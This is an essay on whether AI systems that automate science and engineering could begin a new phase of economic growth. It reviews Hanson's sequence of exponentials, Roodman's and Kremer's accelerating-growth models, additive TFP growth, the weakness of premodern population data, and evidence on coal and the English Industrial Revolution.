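# Whether AI-driven science and engineering begin a new phase of technological change

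## What would count as a new phase of technological change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of the work of scientists and engineers. Some researchers expect it to surpass people at all of that work, and argue that the growth pattern of the industrial era would then end. For about two centuries, the richest economies have grown at a nearly steady rate on ideas that people supplied, and the number of people able to do research has limited how fast those ideas came. A machine researcher, meaning an AI system that does research or engineering that a trained person would otherwise do, would not be subject to that limit. Its owners could run more copies of it, and it could help design its successor.

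The claim is several decades old. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines, and people would not need to invent anything else. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress would speed up sharply once it was driven by greater-than-human minds, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that machine intelligence was the most likely cause of the next jump in economic growth, after farming and industry. Holden Karnofsky coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) in *Forecasting Transformative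 AI, Part 1* (2021) for AI that can do essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

Vinge also cited a remark from the 1950s by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever faster progress leading to a "singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, still made by people. So there were two ideas of a singularity from the start, one about the speed of change and one about who produces it.

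### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2 percent a year, and in about 7 years if it grows by 10 percent. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.) Over a century, 2 percent growth multiplies output by about seven and 10 percent growth by almost 14,000. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, or a little under 5 percent growth a year. That figure includes population growth, so it is well above the growth in income per person.

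All of these are examples of exponential growth, in which the percentage rate is constant and each doubling takes as long as the last. In explosive growth, also known as superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. (Some writers use "explosive" for any growth above 30 percent a year, which would double output in under three years, but a constant 30 percent is still exponential.) In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish a milder version, in which the growth rate climbs without bound but output stays finite at every date, from a version in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. Halving the doubling time with every doubling is enough to produce the infinite version. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the next 17.5, the next 8.75 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 70 years.

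No real economy can reach such a date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that frictions in finite systems typically lower the growth rate long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. The equations can at best describe a limited period of history, and nobody knows how long that period is.

Output can also rise simply because more people work with more machines. Economists therefore usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP is an imperfect measure because it also reflects better management and anything else that the counts of labour and capital miss.

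### Four meanings of "new phase"

The most demanding meaning of a new phase is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Many important inventions fail this test. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but stopped adding to growth once the market was saturated. Suppose an invention adds 20 percent to output over ten years in an economy that otherwise grows at 2 percent a year. Growth runs at nearly 4 percent for a decade and then returns to 2 percent. An observer in year eight could easily mistake this temporary rise for a new phase.

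"New phase" can also mean a change in what limits growth. Hanson suggested that the present limit is human time and attention. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and he counted much of the rest as an indirect cost of labour. He therefore expected little from even a spectacular advance in nanotechnology, because it would make capital cheaper for manufacturers, and manufacturing made up less than 10 percent of the American economy. In this sense, a new phase would begin when something else, perhaps energy or computing power, replaced human time as the scarce input.

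A change in who makes the discoveries could also count as a new phase. Vinge had to look outside economic history for a parallel. He observed that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to outpace people in the same way.

In the weakest sense, a new phase begins when a new general-purpose technology arrives within the same era. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives the usual three criteria for such a technology: it finds uses across many sectors, prompts further inventions there, and keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor and the microprocessor are the standard examples.

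Any of these changes can happen without the others. In a growth model by Charles Jones, which Aghion and colleagues extend, the long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers. If countries could expand their human research workforce at a permanently faster pace, growth would rise for good, even though people still made the discoveries, the supply of people still set the limit, and there was no new general-purpose technology. A permanent energy shortage would slow growth and change what limits it. AI systems that only proved theorems would take over discovery in one field without much effect on the economy. Something of this sort has already begun. Genewein and colleagues list a machine-found proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, all from 2026. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus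 from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still described the effect of generative AI on labour productivity as uncertain.

The four meanings are not equally important. A growth phase is a long period with a typical growth rate and a typical constraint on growth, so a new phase requires a change in both. Good, Vinge and Karnofsky propose machine discoverers as the cause of such a phase. (Hanson proposes a broader cause, machines that replace workers of nearly every kind.) If machine discoverers do not cause a new phase, AI may still be a general-purpose technology, which would make it important in the way that electricity was.

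### Electricity, the computer and farming

Electricity easily meets the criteria for a general-purpose technology. Paul David's study of the electric motor, which Cockburn and colleagues cite, traced its effects through manufacturing, agriculture, retail and house-building. Electricity's effect on the growth rate is harder to determine. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) reproduces Robert Gordon's figures for the United States, in which TFP grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57 percent a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth slowed after fifty good years, though the faster rate must have looked permanent to an economist in 1960. Electricity was also only one cause of that faster growth, along with the internal combustion engine and much else. Throughout, people still made the discoveries, and human labour remained scarce.

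The computer had a smaller effect on the same series. TFP growth recovered to 1.03 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, during the information technology boom, then dropped to 0.40 percent in the decade to 2014. By the end of the 1940s engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of system design, and the cost of computing had begun to fall steadily, but Baily and colleagues date the resulting surge in productivity to some fifty years later. Hanson attributes such modest effects to diminishing returns. The power that a given sum buys in a personal computer had doubled every couple of years, but someone using a word processor noticed only a small improvement, because the computer is one part of a much larger system.

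Steady growth may consist of one general-purpose technology after another. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest step in a process of automation that includes the spinning jenny, steam, electricity and computer chips. American growth was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century while that process continued. Baily and colleagues argue that if earlier digital technologies are already part of the productivity trend and their effect is now fading, generative AI will have to match the contribution of machine learning just to keep growth where it is.

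Farming gives almost the opposite result. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years under farming. Annual growth rose from roughly 0.0003 percent to 0.08 percent, which is tiny by modern standards but was a 250-fold acceleration that lasted for millennia. (Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models such jumps formally.) The constraint also changed, from what wild land yielded to how much land people could cultivate, but humans still made the discoveries. The concept of a general-purpose technology fits slightly awkwardly in a world with hardly any separate sectors, though farming did prompt further inventions and keep improving.

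The early output figures come largely from population estimates and assume that consumption per person stayed near subsistence. Farming made total output grow faster by feeding more people, but income per person would show very little change. Whether a new phase appears to have begun can therefore depend on whether one looks at total output or income per person.

The economic record contains jumps in the growth rate, but no case in which anything other than people took over making discoveries. Precedent therefore cannot settle whether machine researchers would cause such a jump. The answer depends on how research works, and in particular on what a machine researcher could do that a very good instrument cannot.

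### Research tools and machine researchers

Lenses were first used in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they opened whole fields of inquiry. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, is a later example of a tool that did this. Agrawal and colleagues call such instruments "meta technologies", meaning technologies for producing new knowledge. Economists also use the phrase "the invention of a method of inventing", which Zvi Griliches applied to hybrid corn. Breeders gained a general technique for producing varieties suited to many different places, which was far more valuable than any single variety.

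These inventions made researchers much more productive but didn't replace them. A researcher using a microscope still has to choose the specimen, notice when a result is strange, and decide what to try next. If a project takes 100 hours and instruments can do 90 hours of the work, the researcher's part still takes 10 hours even if the instruments are infinitely fast. Better instruments can therefore make the project at most ten times faster.

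Aghion and colleagues derive the same result in a full growth model, assuming that every research task is essential and that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. When machines take over a fixed share of the tasks, technology reaches a higher level but in the long run grows no faster than before, because progress is again limited by the people doing the remaining tasks. When machines take over every task, research no longer depends on human labor and growth becomes explosive. Partial automation can also raise long-run growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, forever, growth settles at a higher steady rate, and if tasks can replace one another more easily, explosive growth can begin before automation is complete. Still, in this model, one good tool, or even a generation of good tools, does not produce a new growth phase.

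Karnofsky makes the point without equations. Computers contribute to innovation, but in 2021 they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so innovation was still limited by the number of human minds, which grows slowly. With PASTA, more ideas would lead to more machine researchers, which would produce more ideas.

Good and Vinge both had machines cleverer than people in mind, but Hanson's argument needs only machines with human-level ability that are cheap to copy. He imagined that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Owners would train a few machines intensively and copy the best of them, whereas each human scientist takes decades to raise and educate. Hanson's version of the claim seems easier to defend, since it does not depend on how far intelligence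 can exceed the human level.

Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology or an invention in the method of invention does little to show whether it begins a new phase. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both, and they expect faster productivity growth as a result. But Cockburn and colleagues give digital computing as an earlier technology that was both, and computers did not end the industrial pattern of growth. To end it, AI would have to take over the part of research that computers left to people.

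Researchers disagree about what would happen next. Tom Davidson sets out the acceleration view in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He argues that if AI substitutes well for human labour, more capital will yield more output, which will in turn yield more capital, and growth will become explosive. The bottleneck view, which Aghion and colleagues put in its standard form, holds that growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", so a few slow tasks can hold back the economy however good machines become at the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the continuity view. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to the internet, and expect its effects to arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

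## Does the long record of growth fall into phases?

AI can begin a new growth phase only if there were earlier ones, and that is uncertain. The world economy clearly grows much faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the growth rate may have jumped a few times and held steady in between, or it may have risen all along as the economy got bigger. Some economists now argue that even in modern economies, productivity rises by about the same amount each year rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls.

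Forecasts depend on which pattern one sees in the record. Someone who sees jumps will ask when the next one is due. Someone who sees continuous acceleration will expect it to resume, and someone who sees constant increments will expect growth rates to keep falling until something makes the increments larger.

### Hanson's sequence of exponentials

Hanson modeled the jumps mathematically, using a series for world output that runs from 2 million BC to 2000. The economic historian Brad De Long had built most of the series from population estimates. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with two newer ones, which left 54 data points.

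Hanson's simplest model adds several exponential curves together. Suppose that 1 percent of an economy grows by 10 percent a year and the rest by 1 percent. Total growth is then 1.09 percent, and hardly anyone would notice the fast sector. By the time that sector makes up half the economy, total growth is 5.5 percent, and it then approaches 10 percent. A sum of four such curves fit the whole series with an average error of 1.8 percent. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, did not match any recognisable way of life. Hanson suspected it was there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

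He therefore tried a formula in which each switch can be fast or slow. If x is the output of the old way of producing and y that of the new, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and as a approaches zero the switch becomes extremely slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The two ways of producing mostly compete if a is above 1 and help each other if it is below 1. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It had a = 0.094 for the switch to industry, which employed workers freed by better farming and gave farmers better technology. This fit needed only three curves and had an average error of 1.7 percent.

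These are the doubling times from both fits, in the version of the paper that Hanson revised in May 2000:

| What grows | Sum of four exponentials | CES fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains (for comparison) | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

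The forecast comes from the right-hand column. The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as brain size, the farming economy about 250 times as fast as hunting, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those factors gives a doubling time for the next phase of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year, which would multiply output by about 67 million.

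Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time changed considerably between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short announcement of the work, put it between one month and four years. The May 2000 version put it at weeks, and the abstract of the December 2000 version put it at "days, not years". These differences came from changes in the analysis, since the world economy had hardly changed in the meantime.

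Growth since then has been slower than a doubling time of 6.3 years implies. The CES fit placed the world in the middle of a long switch to industry, with the new curve overtaking the old one in 2020, so growth should have kept climbing towards 12 percent a year. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is under 4 percent a year. (De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, which would add less than a percentage point.) This error barely affects the forecast for the next phase, however. If the industrial doubling time is 19 years, the same three factors give a new doubling time of four to seven weeks. The forecast is that short almost entirely because it assumes the next jump in the growth rate will again be a hundredfold or more.

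Under Hanson's model, a new phase may also be detectable before it shows up in total output, because the new way of producing should already exist on a small scale and be growing at its own fast rate. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while the world economy took around a century to double. The economy's doubling time later fell to 15 years too. In 2000 Hanson's candidate for the next phase was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he warned that processes that outgrow the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

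### Growth that rises with the size of the economy

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed a model of population without any phases. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) explains the idea in terms of generations. Each generation makes some inventions, and these feed a slightly larger next generation, which makes more inventions than the last. The growth rate therefore depends on how many people there already are. If y is the size of the population (or the economy), then

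growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s is a constant and B measures the effect of scale. With B = 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. With B = 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

Any B above zero leads to infinity at a definite date. This is easiest to see with B = 1, where the yearly increase in y is s × y². Consider 1/y instead of y. By ordinary calculus its yearly change is −(s × y²)/y², which is just −s. So 1/y falls along a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero in a finite time. When 1/y is zero, y is infinite. For other positive values of B the same argument works with y^(−B), which falls by s × B each year. The time left until the infinity comes out as

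1 / (B × current growth rate)

With B = 0.55 and growth of 4 percent, the modeled quantity would reach infinity in 45 years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before.

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a fuller theory in 1993. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a tool or a field, so a larger population benefits from more ideas without having to divide them up. As long as people live near subsistence, the extra output supports more people rather than higher incomes, and more people produce more ideas. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years, comparing the growth rate over each interval with the population at its start. Roodman reports Kremer's estimate of B for the years up to 1960 as 1.22, which means the growth rate rose more than proportionally with population.

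Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2020, as Roodman notes, population was growing by only about 1 percent a year. Their equation failed because richer people stopped having more children. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) dates this change to about 1880, after which higher output was associated with smaller families. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. So the curve fit two thousand years of data but did not predict that higher output would stop leading to more children.

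The failure does not show that growth before 1960 was steady or that acceleration could never resume. The loop works only if more output leads to more researchers. Human population growth stopped providing that link, but machine researchers might provide it, and a population curve contains no information about whether they can.

Roodman's is the most careful model of continuous acceleration. It includes random shocks with lasting effects, because a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which affects its later growth. Earlier authors mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated deviations from it as noise. Fitted to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman's preferred version has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In that version, the median date of the explosion is 2047, and the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69.

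Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast, since it would break the laws of physics. The instability could push output up or down. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production depletes, simulated output shot up and then crashed to zero.

The date is uncertain. Roodman's median moves to 2041 or 2060 when he uses other stretches of the data. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) estimates 2052, give or take ten years. The single accelerating curve that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates a singularity around 2100 from growth between 500 and 1000 CE, and one in the late twentieth century from growth between 1300 and 1950.

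A more serious problem is the direction of the recent errors. In Roodman's results, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is progressively higher in the range that the model allows, but from 1960 onwards each observation is lower in that range than the one before. Growth has fallen short of the curve throughout these later decades, which are the best measured in the series. By the formula above, ignoring random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, and the actual rate was not much more than half of that.

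### Growth by constant amounts

*Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) starts from those well-measured decades. If American total factor productivity (TFP) is set at 1 in 1947, it has since risen by a constant increment of about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of nearly 2.5 percent at first, but only about half that rate after forty years, when TFP had doubled. On this reading, the productivity slowdown that has long puzzled economists appears only because they were comparing the data with an exponential curve that productivity had never followed.

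Philippon fits a straight line and an exponential curve to TFP from 1947 to 1983, then uses each to predict TFP from 1984 to 2019. Both fit the first period about equally well, but in the second the line stays close to actual TFP while the exponential curve climbs far above it. In a sample of 23 countries, ten-year forecasts from the exponential model had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than those from the additive, or straight-line, model.

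Jones, López-Salido and Philippon's *Is Growth Additive?* (2026) repeats the exercise with more elaborate statistics. They begin in 1890 with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth and update it with each year's data. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 the probability of the additive (straight-line) model is close to one, even when the exponential model's trend can drift over time. They find no sustained exponential growth of TFP even in the Asian "miracle" economies. They also concede that a gently accelerating curve, somewhere between a line and an exponential, could fit as well as the line does. Their results are therefore good evidence against steady exponential growth of TFP, but weaker evidence that the path is perfectly straight.

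This picture still has phases, because the increments occasionally change size. American data since 1890 contain one such break, around 1930, which Philippon links to the large-scale use of electricity. British income per person, a cruder measure, adds two more: one between 1650 and 1700, when growth first became positive, and one around 1830. Between the breaks, the trend is close to a straight line.

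A break of this kind is much smaller than one of Hanson's jumps. Jones and colleagues estimate that the break around 1930 eventually made the yearly increment about three and a half times as large. If the postwar trend has continued, American TFP is now about 2.9 times its 1947 level, and the usual increment adds roughly 0.8 percent a year. A second break as large as the first would raise that to just under 3 percent, a little more than in 1947, and the rate would then start to fall again. People would notice the difference, but the last century has already seen growth at close to that rate.

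The additive papers cover much less than Hanson and Roodman do. They measure productivity, whereas total output also grows with population and capital. Even when TFP growth is additive, capital accumulation makes output per hour rise by increasing amounts. The papers don't cover hunting or early farming, and their data stop in 2022, too early for AI to have had any effect. A straight line also doesn't help predict a break. Jones and colleagues point out that neither of their models could have predicted the one in the 1930s.

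### How much of the premodern record is guesswork

Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve both depend on estimates for the period before 1700, which are poor. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) finds that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets and calls the method behind one of them, Colin Clark's (1967), "educated guess-work". The standard estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman warns against taking this agreement as reassurance, because the estimators copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

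Output is even harder to estimate, because it also requires a figure for income per person. Roodman assumes 400 dollars a year for 10,000 BC and fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. By this method, income per person fell slightly between 1300 and 1400, from 551 to 541 dollars. But historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land.

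Only a handful of population estimates exist for the Stone Age. One of Hanson's two replacements, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman redid the paper's multiplication and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to ask about this, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. Hanson's other replacement, 10,000 people in 2 million BC, is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which people today descend, and many more may have been alive. The doubling time for hunting is little more than an average between that starting point and the population when farming began. If the true starting figure was 100,000, the doubling time rises from about 230,000 years to about 370,000. Growth would still be far slower than under farming, but the estimates are too uncertain to justify the three-digit precision of "224,000 years".

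The case for continuous acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed in replying at length to Garfinkel. Suppose population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. Had it grown at the same rate from 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold by 1 CE. Roodman's series starts with roughly 4 million people, so the population in 1 CE would have been an absurd 50 billion or so. Growth must therefore have been much slower before 1 CE than after it, as continuous acceleration requires. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people, which is high but not absurd. The evidence for acceleration before 1500 then mostly disappears. Christiano thought an error of that size quite possible and accepted Garfinkel's point.

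Roodman tested how errors in the early data would affect the results by scaling the early figures up or down by as much as their estimated uncertainty. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The test offers limited reassurance because it moves all the figures in the same direction at once, and an isolated error around 1 CE could change the results more.

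Garfinkel also fitted the equation containing B to the population data before 1700 alone. The plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. In the later discussion, Roodman objected that the essay mostly tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's work, although any B above zero produces a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that testing whether B is above zero was more important. The range also includes many values above zero, so the premodern data do not rule out acceleration, but they are too weak to show it. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the time of the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration lasting ten thousand years.

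### One curve or several

When data are this weak, the conclusion depends a good deal on which idea seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano favours continuous acceleration because it is simpler. Roodman's model has four adjustable numbers, while Hanson's CES fit has eight: a level and a growth rate for each of three curves, and two more for the switches. A curve with eight adjustable numbers can match accidents of history, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. Christiano had also fitted exponentials to simulated histories in which growth accelerated randomly but without any phases. They fitted well there too, and a historian looking at such a simulation would see revolutions in it.

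Christiano added that the idea of separate revolutions is folklore, no better supported than the population figures Garfinkel rejects. The three-exponential model also fits poorly after 1500, when the data improve, because the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another.

Garfinkel doubted that simplicity should count for so much. When something has recently begun to grow faster, an accelerating curve is often the simplest fit, but Garfinkel thinks the real explanation is more often than not a one-off change. Farming and industrial economies also differ in many ways, from their sources of energy to their laws, and most economic historians describe the change from one to the other as a break. Christiano replied that so many differences make a sudden break less likely, because if each changed in its own time, their combined effect would be gradual.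 Garfinkel answered that these features changed within the same few centuries and partly caused one another, but admitted that no account of how this happened is fully satisfying.

In the discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes offered a reason why the two pictures are so hard to tell apart. Every improvement eventually stops adding to growth, as the light bulb did. A long rise consists of many such improvements, and it looks smooth when they come close together and flat when they are far apart. An improvement's effect also depends on the size of its sector. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because nearly everyone worked in agriculture.

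Christiano's argument seems right as a criticism of Hanson's particular numbers. It has less force against the looser claim that something changed once, between about 1600 and 1850, since that claim involves hardly any curve fitting. But the looser claim also predicts almost nothing. Roodman made a similar complaint about Hanson's model, in which each phase is present from the beginning and just takes time to become visible. The model has no equation for how the state of the economy at one moment would bring about a new phase at the next.

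### Three transitions as a sample

Even if Hanson's phases are real, his forecast rests on three speed-ups, and one of them, from animal brains to human hunters, is not economic. Hanson included it for comparison and acknowledged that brain size is not obviously a kind of output.

Even if all three earlier speed-ups count, they cannot support a range as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If so, it has a one-in-four chance of being the largest of the four and the same chance of being the smallest. It therefore has a one-in-two chance of falling outside the range of the first three, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the growth of brains is left out, only two earlier speed-ups remain, and the chance of falling outside their range is two in three.

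The choice of curve makes more difference than this. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost exactly as well as the CES version, but one of its speed-ups is only about fifteenfold and another only fourfold. Hanson uses that fit to calculate next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Two curves that fit past data almost equally well therefore lead to forecasts as far apart as two weeks and four years, a factor of more than 100. Even doubling in four years, or growing about 19 percent a year, would be astonishing.

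Hanson concluded that the method predicts how fast the economy will grow in a new phase more reliably than when that phase will begin. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next phase would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120. He also checked what the models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The CES version got the industrial doubling time almost right but put the switch to industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

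The sample also has no phase that ended without a faster one following it. Hanson's method can estimate how fast a next phase would be, but it is little help in judging whether one will come. Garfinkel rejects the long acceleration but thinks two past jumps would by themselves justify better than even odds of at least one more, at some unspecified time. That conclusion depends heavily on the odds one starts with. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues more cautiously that another acceleration remains plausible whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps. He accepts that if growth rose in jumps, the case is somewhat weaker and has to rest more on theories of how AI would affect research.

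## What did the Industrial Revolution change, and could AI change something similar?

The Industrial Revolution is the only lasting jump in growth that left good records, and England's are among the best. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the time, all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, and they had an excellent reason, according to an essay on VoxEU, an economics website. Food, wool, timber, firewood and feed for horses all came from the land, and the amount of land was fixed. More workers on the same fields produced more in total but less per worker.

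They were wrong about the future because the English economy came to depend less on land. This suggests a parallel with AI. Human labour is now the input that nobody can increase quickly, and AI might relieve that shortage as coal and steam relieved the shortage of land. The strength of the parallel depends first on what happened in England.

### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They rely mainly on wages and population, which historians know better than almost anything else about the medieval economy. The wages are those of unskilled building workers. The population figures before 1540 come from village and manor records. In the simplest version of their model, the real wage is

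W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity (TFP), Z is land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how steeply wages fall as workers crowd onto the same land. Since Z does not change, wages can rise for only two reasons: there are fewer workers, or productivity is higher. Anyone who knows α can work out the first effect and treat the rest as productivity.

The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate α because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a new law held wages down. They estimate α at 0.70, which means that losing a third of the workers raises wages by about a third.

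Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By the 1630s both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Estimates put productivity growth at zero before 1600 and about 2 percent a decade for the next two centuries.

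The most likely turning point is 1600, but the simplest version of the model gives only a 59 percent chance that the change came before 1640. The estimate of zero productivity growth before the turning point is also approximate. Kremer's world population figures imply growth of about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500, and the English data are compatible with that rate too, so they cannot rule out the very slow early acceleration that Kremer and Roodman describe.

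A series by Gregory Clark implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error in the better-known version of Clark's series. Their method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what an extra worker produced. If lords and employers gradually lost the power to underpay workers, the method would overstate productivity growth, though probably not by much.

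### How coal loosened the land constraint

What happened after 1800 depends heavily on what the model includes. These are the average rates of productivity growth per decade in three versions:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land allowed to become less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

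The economists prefer the last row, for which they add data on capital and land rents after 1760. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and its capital stock also grew quickly. If land had remained as important as before, so many more workers and machines competing for the same land would have raised rents sharply. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important.

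In the full model, land's exponent in the production function falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 in 1860. Doubling both labour and capital on a fixed amount of land raises output by 38 percent with the first exponent and by 64 percent with the second. About two-thirds of what would otherwise look like productivity growth after 1810 comes from this weaker dependence on land.

Technology was still important, because an invention, the steam engine, loosened the economy's dependence on land. Once land mattered less, the same rate of productivity growth raised wages much more. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have multiplied wages by four in the old economy and by 18 in the economy of 1860.

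The obvious cause is coal, which provides energy without needing forests or pasture. It supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850. Total energy use in 1850 was almost eleven times its 1700 level, and nearly all of the increase came from coal.

Coal already provided half of all energy in 1700, before anyone had a practical steam engine. People burned it for heat, in place of firewood. Steam engines later turned that heat into motion, so coal could replace animal and human muscle too. Bouscasse and colleagues give steam most of the credit, but their model holds land's importance constant until the 1760s because their capital data begin only then, so it could not have detected an earlier decline. Some of the productivity growth they find after 1600 may really be the effect of coal replacing wood.

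Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, test the role of coal with different data, the sizes of European cities between 1300 and 1900. Being close to a coalfield made no difference to a city's growth before 1750, but cities near coal grew substantially faster after that. Growing cities might have led people to open mines nearby, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also use the location of rock from the Carboniferous period, when most of Europe's coal formed, because cities could not have affected where that rock lies.

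In an earlier version of their paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke estimated that coal explained around 60 percent of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900. That figure may be too high as a measure of coal's effect on the whole economy, because the method compares cities with one another, and some people who moved to coal towns would otherwise have lived and worked in another town.

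Not everyone accepts that coal mattered so much. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes a calculation by Clark and David Jacks, who used coal rents and the prices of coal and firewood to estimate how Britain would have fared without its coal deposits. They found that the deposits contributed negligibly to growth, though the exercise is speculative. The evidence from cities seems stronger because it comes from what happened in over two thousand places rather than from a hypothetical economy. But it is better evidence that coal affected where growth took place than of how much growth there would have been without coal.

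### Which explanations compete and which combine

In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the existing estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. If they were right, output per person was already fairly high by the mid-eighteenth century, so there must have been substantial growth before then. Their gradualist view competes with the idea of a sudden leap around 1800 and fits well with productivity growth that began around 1600 and later sped up.

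Slow productivity growth also fits the coal story, since a constraint can loosen gradually. Growth of 5 percent a decade is about half a percent a year, roughly as slow as American TFP growth after 1970, which economists regard as a slump. The last phase of technological change was hardly visible in the productivity figures, so a new one may not be either.

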